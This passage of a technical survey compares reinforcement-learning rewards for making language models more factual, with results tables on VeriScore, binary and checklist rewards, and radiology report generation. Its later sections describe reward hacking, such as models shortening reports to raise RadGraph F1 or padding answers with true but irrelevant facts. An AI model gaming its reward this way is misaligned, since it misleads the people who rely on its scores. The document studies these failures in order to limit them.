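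Training used four answers to each of about 4,000 questions, which another model had written in the style of real chatbot conversations. Checking these 16,000 answers one at a time would take 22 days with the original VeriScore, at two minutes each, but about 22 hours with the faster, parallel version, at five seconds each. The faster scorer still needed 32 high-end GPUs, as many as the training updates did. Checking the answers by hand would have cost about \$64,000, at an estimated \$4 each.

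The researchers first put Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct through a round of supervised fine-tuning. The model wrote ten answers to each of 3,000 other questions, and they trained it by maximum likelihood on the most precise answer to each. Starting from this fine-tuned model, they compared online training by a version of GRPO with DPO, which learns from pairs of answers. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The last column is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

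| Training | Precision | Supported claims | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 23.5 | – |
| Supervised | 55.9 | 17.5 | 51.0 |
| Supervised, then DPO | 67.8 | 25.7 | 37.8 |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |

Online training raised precision by 23.1 points, and gains on individual benchmarks ranged from 19 to 33 points. Unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer, while supported claims increased. DPO achieved nearly the same precision, but its answers were clearly worse overall.

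For the final tests, the researchers used the original VeriScore, which runs on different language models from the fast version. This makes it less likely that the trained model had merely learned one judge's quirks. It does not protect against flaws that both versions share, such as giving credit for irrelevant facts, and nobody checked the answers by hand.

### Failing an answer for one false statement

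Chen, Asai and colleagues use a binary reward that is 0 if any part of an answer contradicts the retrieved pages and 1 otherwise. They searched the web for up to ten pages on each question and discarded questions with fewer than three. The checker compares each answer with the eight most relevant passages. It skips claim extraction, which makes scoring two to four times faster than with VeriScore.

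They trained two Qwen3 models on questions from real chatbot conversations and tested them on biographies and on WildHallucination, a benchmark of long factual answers. The table shows the average percentage of claims that the evidence did not support. The last column is the larger model's score on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares the tested model's answers with another system's.

| Training | Errors, Qwen3-8B | Errors, Qwen3-4B | AlpacaEval, Qwen3-8B |
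|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 66.2 | 54.7 |
| Supervised | 60.9 | 63.8 | 55.7 |
| DPO | 53.4 | 58.7 | 53.0 |
| Online, general quality reward | 65.4 | 68.1 | 55.0 |
| Online, VeriScore reward | 40.6 | 46.9 | 42.2 |
| Online, binary reward | 37.5 | 37.7 | 53.9 |

The binary reward gave the lowest error rate for both models and barely changed the larger model's AlpacaEval score. A reward for general quality made the answers less accurate. On biographies, the 8B model's claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6 per answer, while correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so it made about three quarters fewer false claims. However, 45.8% of the claims in its biographies lacked support.

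The comparison with VeriScore is not entirely fair to graded rewards. The VeriScore reward in this experiment measured only the percentage of supported claims, without the relevance term that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had added to prevent the kind of loss that appears in the AlpacaEval column. VeriScore also counts a claim as an error if no retrieved page mentions it, while the binary check lets such a claim pass.

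### All-or-nothing scoring and partial credit

The main argument for all-or-nothing scoring is that it never rewards adding a doubtful claim. If an answer passes the check with probability $P$, adding an independent claim that passes with probability $q$ changes the probability to $Pq$, which is at most $P$. A precision reward can increase when the model adds a claim that is probably false, if the rest of the answer is even less accurate. This may be why supported claims rose under Meta's reward while total claims fell by more than half under the all-or-nothing reward, although the experiments used different models.

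A binary reward also makes it harder to gain reward through small changes in style. A graded scorer might give a vague answer a few hundredths more than a specific one, and training would reinforce the vagueness. Under a binary reward, a change in wording affects the reward only if it changes the verdict. Chen, Asai and colleagues saw this difference in their examples, where training on VeriScore led to more general statements.

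The main argument for partial credit is that an answer can improve without earning a higher binary reward. A biography with ten errors and one with a single error both score 0, so the model does not learn that the second is better. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends graded rewards where quality can be measured in degrees, but warns that a model can raise a graded reward without improving if the measure differs from the real goal.

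Long answers make the problem worse. Suppose each claim independently has a 90% chance of passing. An answer with 30 claims then passes about 4% of the time, and 71% of groups of eight such answers have identical scores, which leaves nothing to learn from. With 13 claims per answer, the pass rate is 25%, and only 10% of groups have identical scores. Chen, Asai and colleagues did not try their binary reward with supervised training or DPO because, for too many questions, all the answers received the same score.

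The binary reward also has no term for completeness. In their method, the KL penalty keeps the model from writing very little. When the penalty was too weak, the answers became short and uninformative.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, tested this weakness directly. They had language models write a checklist for each question, with the points that a good answer should cover. They then trained Qwen3-4B with several rewards. The strictest was 1 if every factual sentence had support and 0 otherwise. Another added Meta's terms for detail and preference to this strict check. The best compromise was

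$$r = 0.5\,G + 0.4\,C + 0.1\,w$$

where $G$ is the strict check, $C$ is the share of the checklist that the answer covers, with extra weight on the required points, and $w$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's. An answer with one unsupported sentence loses the 0.5 but can still earn the rest.

| Reward | Fully supported answers | Checklist coverage | Claims per answer | Creative writing comparisons won |
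|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Support, detail, preference | 30.8% | 41.8% | 19.9 | 20.6% |
| Support, checklist, preference | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 29.2% |
| Checklist only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 37.6% |

The strict reward nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the model covered less of what the question required and became worse at creative writing. The effect was stronger in an 8B model based on Llama, whose answers shrank from 19.4 claims to 8.6. This conflicts with Chen, Asai and colleagues' finding that a binary reward preserves correct content. A likely reason is that Wang and colleagues failed any answer with an unsupported sentence, whereas the earlier check failed answers only for contradictions.

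Their results mostly concern questions that come with documents or that the model can answer fairly well. When the Qwen models wrote biographies from memory, fewer than 1% were fully supported, whichever of these rewards was used in training. If almost every answer fails, the model can learn very little from an all-or-nothing check.

*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) offers a different form of partial credit. The model states a confidence for each claim, and the factuality reward is

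$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{N} (z_k - \varepsilon)$$

where $z_k$ is 1 if claim $k$ is correct and 0 if it is not. Each claim carries a fixed cost $\varepsilon$, so adding one raises the average reward only if its chance of being correct exceeds $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, for example, the model gains from any claim that is more likely true than false. Unlike with a precision reward, this threshold does not fall when the rest of the answer is bad. To discourage padding, answers that fail separate tests of relevance and quality earn −1.

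*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng et al., 2026), the most direct comparison of the two main rewards, found almost no difference between them. It trained four models with each reward and scored them with VeriScore on five benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 61.5 to 68.0 with the VeriScore reward and to 68.1 with the binary one. Qwen3-8B started at 65.6 and ended at 65.2 and 65.8. Scores under the two rewards never differed by more than 0.7 points. If the binary reward had again removed three quarters of Qwen's false claims while keeping the true ones, Qwen's score should have risen clearly. The binary reward's large advantage in the original study may therefore depend on that study's test questions or training settings.

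### Rewards that need no search during training

Li and colleagues do all their searching before training begins. The model first writes eight answers to each question. A program extracts the claims and compares each one with ten Wikipedia documents, and a language model labels it as supported, refuted or undecided. The supported claims, without duplicates or unimportant details, become a checklist for that question. The supported and refuted claims are also used to train a small truthfulness model, which scores any claim from 0 to 1 without looking anything up.

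During training, a language model compares each new answer with the checklist. If the answer agrees with $c$ items, contradicts $d$ and omits $m$, two of the rewards are

$$R_{\text{recall}} = \frac{c}{c+d+m}, \qquad R_{\text{precision}} = \frac{c}{c+d}$$

The first two rewards cover only facts on the checklist. The third is the average truthfulness score of all claims in the answer, including those not on the checklist. The best version weighted the three rewards 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and added smaller terms for general quality, length and format.

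For example, an answer might agree with 12 items on a 20-item checklist, contradict three and omit five. Its recall is 0.60 and its precision is 0.80. If its claims have an average truthfulness score of 0.70, the combined factual reward is also 0.70. After a one-time preparation of 20 hours, computing this reward takes about two seconds per answer with parallel processing, compared with 11 seconds for VeriScore.

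The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B, trained directly from the pretrained model. Recall, precision and the percentage of comparisons won are for LongFact, a benchmark of questions that require answers of several paragraphs.

| Reward | FActScore | Recall | Precision | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.8 | 61.4 | 68.5 | – |
| FActScore | 54.8 | 63.4 | 69.0 | 54.7 |
| Checklist only | 48.8 | 72.9 | 67.2 | 95.0 |
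| Truthfulness only | 69.6 | 63.3 | 79.3 | 36.8 |
| Checklist and truthfulness | 61.2 | 77.6 | 70.4 | 94.6 |

The checklist alone made answers more complete but hardly more accurate. The truthfulness model alone produced the most accurate answers, but judges usually preferred the untrained model's answers. Combining the two beat the FActScore reward in every column. The 94.6% was measured against a pretrained model with no training as a chatbot, which makes it less impressive. The method also worked at other model sizes, raising FActScore from 36.6 to 55.0 at 7B and from 40.0 to 59.3 at 32B.

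The method risks being circular because the model's own answers determine what counts as a good answer. The checklist omits any fact that appears in none of the eight samples, however important it is. The truthfulness model was trained only on the original model's claims, so it may misjudge new claims that the model makes during training. If it gives a common misconception a high score, the method doesn't use a search to correct the error. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method could reinforce the original model's mistakes.

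Checking claims against Wikipedia makes the reward less circular, because a false claim can enter the checklist only if that check also fails. The gains on FActScore, which looks up evidence, show that the reward tracks something outside the model. But FActScore also relies on Wikipedia, so it can miss errors in Wikipedia itself. Li and colleagues present the limit on new facts as deliberate, since they want the model to state facts it has already learned.

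In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) look for this knowledge in the model's internal activations. They train small classifiers, called probes, on these activations to predict how a stronger model with web search would grade a claim. When a probe flags a claim, the model can keep, retract or correct it. Other probes then score the retraction or correction, at about one ninetieth of the cost of the search-based grader. These reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training cannot raise its reward by changing its own activations.

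The complete system made Gemma-3-12B 58% less likely to produce false claims. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the model itself making fewer false claims. The rest came from a monitoring system that inserted corrections while the model was writing, choosing each one from 32 candidates.

### Online training compared with DPO and supervised training

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta found that online training and DPO reached almost the same factual precision, but online training won 54.4% of comparisons and DPO only 37.8%. Much of this difference came from the reward. They chose the DPO pairs by precision, requiring the two answers to be of similar length, whereas the online reward also included relevance. When they trained online for precision alone, the model won 43.5% of comparisons, so about 6 of the 17 percentage points remain when both methods optimize only precision.

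Chen, Asai and colleagues found a larger difference in accuracy. When both methods used VeriScore as the scorer, DPO lowered Qwen3-8B's error rate by 8.5 points and online training lowered it by 21.3. They attribute DPO's weaker result to its training answers, which the original model wrote before training. Even the preferred answers contain errors, and the answers do not change as the model improves. But online training with VeriScore also lowered the AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points, while DPO lowered it only slightly.

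Li and colleagues provide the best-controlled comparison, because they tested two rewards with both methods. All the runs in the table started from the same 14B model after supervised training. Recall and win rate are again for LongFact.

| Training | FActScore | Recall | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 48.7 | 40.3 | – |
| DPO, FActScore | 53.0 | 40.7 | 47.2 |
| GRPO, FActScore | 57.6 | 40.6 | 29.6 |
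| DPO, checklist and truthfulness | 54.9 | 43.2 | 56.9 |
| GRPO, checklist and truthfulness | 55.7 | 66.8 | 79.3 |

Online training had a stronger effect than DPO with either reward. With FActScore, it raised accuracy more but made the answers much less useful. With the broader reward, it greatly increased completeness. It is therefore the better choice only if the reward covers what users want from an answer, and DPO does less damage if it doesn't.

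An independent test was much less favorable to both approaches. Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five factuality methods, including Meta's, using them to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. None substantially improved on the original model. In their run of Meta's method, precision on biographies rose by 1.1 points, compared with 21.2 in the original study, and the number of supported claims fell. However, they trained for only 400 steps, about a tenth of the original run, and updated a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The average reward barely changed during those steps. This suggests that the method gives no quick gains with such limited training, but the experiment is weak evidence of what full training would achieve.

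Supervised training can also do better than the results at Meta suggest. Luo and colleagues use VeriScore to label each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then revises the final answer to keep only what the reliable steps support, and the model learns to write both the labels and the revised answer. With this training alone, Qwen3-8B scored 69.1 on their benchmarks, compared with 65.8 for the better of the two online rewards, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 71.8, compared with 68.1. Most of the gain probably came from teaching the model which of its own statements to leave out, because the revised answers added almost no new information. Part of it may still come from GPT-5's editing, which the online methods did not have.

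## Assigning credit to words and sentences

A single score for a whole text gives every word the same advantage, so in a radiology report "there is" gets as much credit as "effusion".

Suppose a model writes, "The heart is normal in size. The lungs are clear. There is a small left effusion. There is no pneumothorax. The bones are intact." The X-ray shows no effusion, but the other four sentences are correct. A scorer that returns the share of correct sentences gives this report 0.8. If 70% of the model's sentences are correct on average, the baseline is 0.7 and every word has an advantage of 0.1, so training makes the false sentence more likely.

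Over many reports, the error averages out. If each sentence is correct or false independently of the others, reports containing a particular false sentence score 0.56 on average, which gives that sentence an average advantage of −0.14, compared with 0.06 for a true sentence. But training still reinforces 24% of false sentences, because the other four happen to be correct, and it discourages 35% of true ones. Grading each sentence separately and dividing by five would give every false sentence −0.14 and every true one 0.06.

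Most practical methods instead multiply the advantage $A$ by a weight $w_t$ for each word:

$$\hat g = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, A\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

When every weight is 1, this is the ordinary policy gradient. A weight that depends only on the input and the preceding words changes how fast the model learns at that position, but the average update there still favors the better words. A weight that depends on the word the model chose, or on what came later, can also change the direction of the average update, and the baseline term may no longer average to zero.

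### Weighting the diagnostic words

*Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduced DiTPO, which adds such weights to GRPO. Each weight is 1 plus a measure of the word's importance. One version measures importance with TF-IDF, which is high for words that are frequent in one sampled report but rare in the others for the same image. The other uses the gradient of CheXbert, which also supplies the reward. This gradient measures how strongly a small change in each word's embedding would affect CheXbert's scores for the diseases in the reference report. *GRAIL* (2026) applies a similar idea outside radiology.

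The table shows results on MIMIC-CXR for a three-billion-parameter model. DiTPO here uses the CheXbert weights.

| Training | Cases used | Diagnostic F1 | RadGraph F1 | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | – | 0.385 | – | – |
| GRPO | All | 0.507 | 0.246 | 0.261 |
| DiTPO | All | 0.516 | 0.289 | 0.311 |
| GRPO | Random 20% | 0.502 | 0.262 | 0.278 |
| DiTPO | Diverse 20% | 0.516 | 0.231 | 0.258 |

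With all the cases, ordinary GRPO raised diagnostic F1 by 0.122 and the weights added only 0.009. The TF-IDF version reached 0.511. CheXbert supplied the reward, the weights and the final F1, so the gains on RadGraph and GREEN are better evidence that the weights help. Lu and colleagues also masked 10% of the words in 10,000 sampled reports. CheXbert's labels changed 32.7% of the time when the masked words had the highest gradient weights, 25.6% when they had the highest TF-IDF weights and 16.4% when they were chosen at random. These results confirm that the gradient weights identify words CheXbert relies on, which may not be the words a radiologist would choose.

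The CheXbert weights can also bias training towards reporting too much, because they consider only diseases that the reference contains. Suppose 40% of a set of similar-looking X-rays show a small effusion, and the model cannot tell which ones. If a correct report earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, the model should learn to leave the effusion out. But suppose a correct mention has a weight of 2 and everything else has a weight of 1. If the model mentions the effusion with probability $p$ and the baseline is the mean reward for each image, the average update to the logit is

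$$p(1-p)\big[0.4\,(2-p) - 0.6\big]$$

Without the weights, the bracket would be −0.2, and mentions would become steadily rarer. With them, it is positive until $p$ reaches 0.5, so the model ends up mentioning the effusion half the time. The experimental evidence for this effect is mixed. In the 20% runs, DiTPO had higher recall than GRPO (0.614 vs. 0.549) and lower precision (0.493 vs. 0.520), which is consistent with the example. With all the cases, precision rose and recall stayed the same.

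Rare words may not need extra weight. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that improbable words already produce large gradients and can dominate an update without being responsible for the score, so one method it describes gives them less weight.

### Choosing cases where the model's reports disagree

Multiplying the advantage by a weight has no effect when the advantage is zero, as it was for the 35.5% of groups in Lu and colleagues' full data that had identical rewards. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) instead adds a token reward to the advantage. This provides a signal even in tied groups, but training then also optimizes the token reward, which may not agree with the original score.

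Lu and colleagues try to avoid ties by choosing which images to train on, without using reference reports. Before reinforcement learning, the model writes ten reports for each image and CheXbert labels them. They compute the standard deviation of each of the 14 labels across the ten reports and add up the 14 values. If half the reports mention an effusion, that label contributes 0.5, and if all ten agree, it contributes nothing. They rank the images by this total and draw the image at rank $r$ with probability proportional to $1/\log(r+1)$.

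Only 16.9% of groups in the selected 20% had identical rewards. This is hard to reconcile with the formula, which gives every case almost the same chance of selection. Among the roughly 270,000 training cases, the median case is only 6% more likely to be drawn than the last-ranked one. Even if every tied group ranked at the bottom, the formula would reduce the share of ties only to about 33%. The actual selection probably favored diverse cases more strongly than the formula implies.

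The claim that 20% of the cases are enough also holds only for diagnostic F1. The run on selected cases matched the full-data run on F1 but scored well below it on the broader measures, RadGraph and GREEN, where it also scored below a random 20%. The random 20% already reached an F1 of 0.502, so most of the saving came from redundancy in the data.

### Checking reasoning sentence by sentence

When a model reasons before answering, a reward for the final answer leaves the reasoning unchecked. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested a small reasoning model on questions about news articles. The articles supported 67% of its answers, but they supported every sentence of the reasoning in only 6% of cases.

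Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, argue that rewarding only correct answers contributes to such errors because it makes the gradient noisy. Suppose the model produces the correct answer $y^*$ with probability $p$ and earns 1 for it and 0 for anything else. The REINFORCE estimate is zero with probability $1-p$ and $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^* \mid x)$ with probability $p$, so its variance is

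$$p(1-p)\,\big\|\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^* \mid x)\big\|^2$$

As they acknowledge in their proof, the noise grows relative to the gradient as $p$ shrinks. The standard deviation divided by the size of the average gradient is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which rises from 1 at $p = 0.5$ to about 10 at $p = 0.01$. But they state in their theorem that this variance is extremely high when $p$ is small, although the factor $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.25 to about 0.01 over the same range.

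The proof also assumes a single correct answer and no baseline, while the experiments use GRPO, which has a baseline. GRPO's main difficulty with rare successes is tied groups, in which every answer receives the same reward. At a success rate of 0.01, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct answer.

Noise can slow learning or leave a model stuck on a wrong answer, but it doesn't explain why false statements would become more common than before training. Some of Li and Ng's evidence also comes from models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's outputs. One of these, with seven billion parameters, truthfully answered 6.9% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, compared with 36.7% for a standard Qwen model of the same size. Policy-gradient variance cannot explain this decline, because it was caused by supervised imitation.

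Their remedy, called FSPO, splits the reasoning into sentences and compares each one with Wikipedia passages. A sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. The reward is the answer's correctness plus the average sentence score. After GRPO has computed the advantage $A$, FSPO adjusts it for each sentence:

- Supported sentence: $+|A|$
- Contradicted sentence: $-|A|$
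- Neither: $A$

In an answer with an advantage of −1, a supported sentence thus gets +1. This prevents a wrong answer from discouraging true sentences, but the update no longer follows the gradient of the stated reward. If a true but irrelevant sentence leads the model to a wrong answer, the reward's gradient may discourage it, while FSPO always reinforces it. The rule also provides no signal when $A$ is zero, although the sentence scores in the reward make this less likely.

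In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection about true but irrelevant statements, but they reduce the advantage and never reverse its sign. Unsupported steps get less credit in a good answer, and supported steps get less of the penalty in a bad one. All other steps keep the full advantage. A step counts as supported only if it uses the evidence needed for the question, so the training data must identify that evidence. The weights still depend on what the model wrote, so this method is biased too. Across three benchmarks that require combining several facts, it lowered hallucination rates by an average of 4.7 points compared with earlier reinforcement learning methods, and raised correctness by 1.6.

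Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 questions with evidence and about 8,000 mathematics problems. Its truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, and its accuracy rose from 65.2% to 89.5% on grade-school mathematics and from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval. In HaluEval, however, the model only has to choose the correct answer from two candidates, so the score does not measure how often it writes false statements. These gains include the effect of ordinary reinforcement learning. In a separate comparison, FSPO scored higher than GRPO with the same combined reward on HaluEval and competition mathematics, which suggests that the adjustment itself helped.

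Nie and colleagues got a less favorable result when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with FSPO. Averaged over five reading benchmarks, its answer accuracy was higher than with GRPO (54.2 versus 38.7), but a judge found fewer of its answers faithful to the source (69.5% versus 77.3%). They were comparing FSPO with their own method, which scored 62.3 on accuracy and 79.8% on faithfulness.

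Their method stops at the first unsupported sentence and generates a new continuation from the text before it. The two versions share a beginning, so any difference in reward must come from their endings. If the original earns 0 and the new version earns 1, the shared part gets credit for the average, 0.5, and the two endings get an additional −0.5 and +0.5. This measures the effect of an error more directly than a fixed sign rule does, but the estimate is still biased because the method resamples only after the checker has flagged a sentence. They also add direct rewards for each reasoning sentence when the final answer is correct.

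### Separate rewards for reasoning and diagnosis

Different parts of the output can also receive different rewards. *Think Through Uncertainty* applies its factuality reward only to the words of the claims, so that this stage does not directly train the stated confidences. *HERO* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates the rewards for a radiology model that first describes the image and then lists its diagnoses. Four rewards for quality apply only to the description, and two rewards for correct diagnoses apply only to the list. Three shared rewards, including one for agreement between the two parts, count fully for the list and at half weight for the description. GRPO then standardizes the advantages of each part separately.

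The list comes after the description and cannot change it, so withholding the description's rewards from the list removes noise without changing the average direction of the updates. Withholding the list's rewards from the description causes bias, because the description can change the list. A correct description may lead to a correct diagnosis, but it gets no direct credit from the rewards for correct diagnoses, which have more than half of the total weight.

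HERO also weights words by TF-IDF, with extra weight for disease names, but rescales the weights to average 1 in each output so that an output with many diagnostic words doesn't get a larger update overall. Finally, a gate multiplies the whole update by $1/(1+e^{-5C})$, where $C$ measures from −1 to 1 how well the description and the correct labels support the diagnoses. At $C = 0.5$ the factor is 0.92, and at $C = -0.5$ it is 0.08. The gate limits the reinforcement of unsupported diagnoses, but it also shrinks the penalty for them, so an output with a strongly negative advantage and badly unsupported diagnoses hardly affects the policy update.

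On MIMIC-CXR, the complete HERO method raised RadGraph F1 from 0.317 to 0.354 and CheXbert micro F1 from 0.558 to 0.574, compared with ordinary GRPO. The contribution of each component is less certain. Two runs with the separate advantages and word weights but no gate had RadGraph scores of 0.343 and 0.298. They appear to differ only in whether the reward included $C$, yet the gap between them is larger than HERO's total gain. On 500 cases with human labels, HERO's reports had a micro F1 of 0.523, compared with 0.510 for the best competing system.

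### Editing the sampled reports

None of these weights can reinforce a finding the model never mentions. HERO therefore sometimes adds the reference text to a group whose rewards are low and nearly equal. *EditGRPO* (Zhang, Malon and colleagues, 2025) makes smaller changes. Most chest X-rays are normal, so a model can earn a good average reward by always reporting no abnormality, and a group of such reports provides no signal.

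EditGRPO samples five reports per image and adds an edited copy of each. A program compares the medical entities in the copy with those in the reference. It replaces a sentence that contradicts the reference, replaces or deletes one that contains an unsupported finding, or appends a reference sentence when the copy omits its finding. The edited copy usually scores higher than the original, which gives the model a difference in scores to learn from.

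But the model did not sample the inserted words. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) explains that a correct estimate must weight text by its probability under the model divided by its probability under the process that produced it. If the editor always inserts a reference sentence containing a word that the model would have chosen with probability 0.001, that word's weight should be 0.001. EditGRPO instead recomputes the edited report's probability under the model and treats the report as the model's own sample, so the word starts with a weight of 1, which is 1,000 times too large. *REX-RAG* (2025) derives the same excess weight for inserted text in general and warns that it can rapidly drive down the probability of inserted words with negative advantages.

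With the correct weight, the edit would have almost no effect, so the method is useful because of its bias. In effect, EditGRPO adds likelihood training on selected reference sentences, weighted by how the edited report scores. Methods that add an expert's solutions to a group involve a similar choice. *MOER* (2026) follows the common practice of setting the expert's unknown probability to 1, which gives improbable words tiny weights. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025) increases these weights again so that the model can learn from the words. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that even ordinary GRPO has some bias, because its correction for outdated samples lowers variance by ignoring changes in the probability of the preceding words.

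The table compares versions of a three-billion-parameter model on MIMIC-CXR. EditGRPO builds on Dr. GRPO. The reward combines CheXbert micro F1, RadGraph F1 and RaTE, a score that compares medical entities by meaning. The last column shows the average of seven clinical measures.

| Training | CheXbert micro F1 | RadGraph F1 | GREEN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 0.514 | 0.294 | 0.358 | 0.440 |
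| Dr. GRPO | 0.547 | 0.296 | 0.363 | 0.453 |
| EditGRPO, whole report | 0.535 | 0.255 | 0.311 | 0.438 |
| EditGRPO, sentences | 0.559 | 0.284 | 0.383 | 0.472 |

Sentence edits improved the average and GREEN, a metric that was not in the reward, but they did not improve RadGraph, even though the reward included it. Editing the whole report did worse than likelihood training alone. The bias is a plausible reason, because longer edits insert more words that the model would not have written. Sentence edits had a larger advantage on PadChest, a Spanish collection that the model had not trained on, where their average was 0.260, compared with 0.193 for Dr. GRPO.

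Zhao and colleagues' comparison gives less reason for confidence in EditGRPO. When they rescored several systems under one protocol, EditGRPO had a CheXbert micro F1 of 0.517 on MIMIC-CXR, about the same as the 0.519 of a Qwen model with only supervised training.

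## Reward hacking and the means of limiting it

Better baselines and finer credit assignment help a model raise its score, but every scorer makes mistakes. How much harm these mistakes do depends mainly on whether the model's wording affects them.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a checker passes true texts at rate $t$ and false ones at rate $f$, regardless of wording. The expected reward is then

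$$\mathbb{E}[r] = f + (t-f)\,\Pr(\text{true})$$

Since $f$ is constant, the gradient is $t-f$ times the gradient that a perfect checker would give. With $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.2$, the gradient points in the same direction and is 0.7 times as large. A checker that wrongly passes a fifth of all false texts can therefore still train a model to be more truthful.

These errors do add noise, especially on hard questions. If only 1% of the model's answers to a question are true, the true answers that this checker passes make up 0.9% of all answers, and the false ones it passes make up 19.8%. About 96% of the answers that training reinforces are therefore false. Training still makes false answers less likely on average, but only because the checker rejects most of them.

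The outcome changes if the pass rates depend on wording. Suppose the model can write in a plain style or a textbook style, and 60% of its texts are true in either. For the plain style, the pass rates are those above, so the average reward is $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.62$. For the textbook style, the checker passes 95% of true texts and 50% of false ones, so the average reward is $0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$. Training moves the model towards the textbook style, although its texts are no more likely to be true. In that style, $t-f$ is 0.45 instead of 0.7, so the pressure to be truthful is weaker.

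Reward hacking occurs when a generator raises its reward without improving its text. It doesn't require intent to deceive, because the policy gradient reinforces whatever scores well. A checker's overall accuracy is a poor guide to the risk, since two checkers that are each right 85% of the time can differ in whether their errors depend on the text's wording. A generator can exploit even an error that looks random if the checker repeats it whenever it is given the same text.

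### Leaving findings out

The clearest radiology example comes from Gundersen and colleagues, who trained RadVLM with four rewards. GLEU measures overlap in short word sequences. They used the complete variant of the RadGraph reward, the strictest of the three.

| Reward | Characters per report | CheXbert micro F1 | CheXbert macro F1 | RadGraph F1 | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 207 | 49.0 | 30.5 | 19.0 | 29.1 |
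| RadCliQ | 171 | 57.0 | 33.4 | 25.8 | 32.7 |
| BERTScore | 206 | 56.5 | 35.1 | 23.9 | 33.1 |
| GLEU | 209 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 25.3 | 33.7 |
| RadGraph | 93 | 34.1 | 18.4 | 20.1 | 23.5 |

Training with the RadGraph reward cut the reports to less than half their length and lowered their scores on GREEN and both CheXbert measures. It barely improved RadGraph F1, which rose much more under the other three rewards. However, the table reports the partial variant of RadGraph, so the score that training optimized may have risen more.

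A likely cause is the way F1 treats uncertain details. If a report has $n$ items, $m$ of them match, and the reference has $N$ items, then $F_1 = 2m/(n+N)$. Adding an item that has probability $q$ of matching raises the expected score only if

$$\frac{2(m+q)}{n+N+1} > \frac{2m}{n+N}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad q > \frac{F_1}{2}$$

When a report scores 0.4, adding an item with less than a 20% chance of matching lowers its expected score. Under the complete variant, the location of an opacity must match in every detail, and few of the relations that Delbrouck and colleagues' model wrote did so. A bare "no pneumothorax" is much more likely to match, so a short list of common statements may earn the highest expected score.

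Yet Delbrouck and colleagues had used RadGraph rewards successfully in 2022. Even their complete variant raised CheXbert F1, so its strictness cannot fully explain why the reward later failed for Gundersen and colleagues. The other terms used in training probably matter more. The 2022 reward gave BERTScore the same weight as RadGraph, and training kept a small likelihood term. Both discourage a report from ending after a few words. Gundersen and colleagues used RadGraph as the only reward, with only a KL penalty to restrain it.

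Their BERTScore run supports this explanation, since it kept reports at full length and nearly matched RadCliQ on CheXbert micro F1. BERTScore may have produced much of the improvement that the 2022 study credited to RadGraph. But the two studies also used different models and versions of RadGraph, and neither varied these factors one at a time.

GLEU's good results are another reason not to judge a reward by how clinical it looks. GLEU only measures word overlap, but it worked better than RadCliQ, a detailed clinical score, because it was harder to score well on with a fragment of a report. Its lead on GREEN may be partly due to report length, however. Gundersen and colleagues note that models can raise their GREEN scores by writing longer reports, and the models trained on GLEU wrote reports 22% longer than those trained on RadCliQ.

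### Adding true but irrelevant facts

A reward for detail discourages omission but encourages padding. In an early experiment, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues asked their model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was precise and detailed but mostly irrelevant to the question. They point out that, in the extreme case, a model could answer every question with the same Wikipedia article.

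They measured the problem by training with different combinations of their three reward terms. The number after "detail" is the weight $\lambda$ on that term, and the relevance term always has a weight of 0.1.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision, detail 0.01 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
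| Precision, relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| Precision, detail 0.01, relevance | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| Precision, detail 0.1, relevance | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

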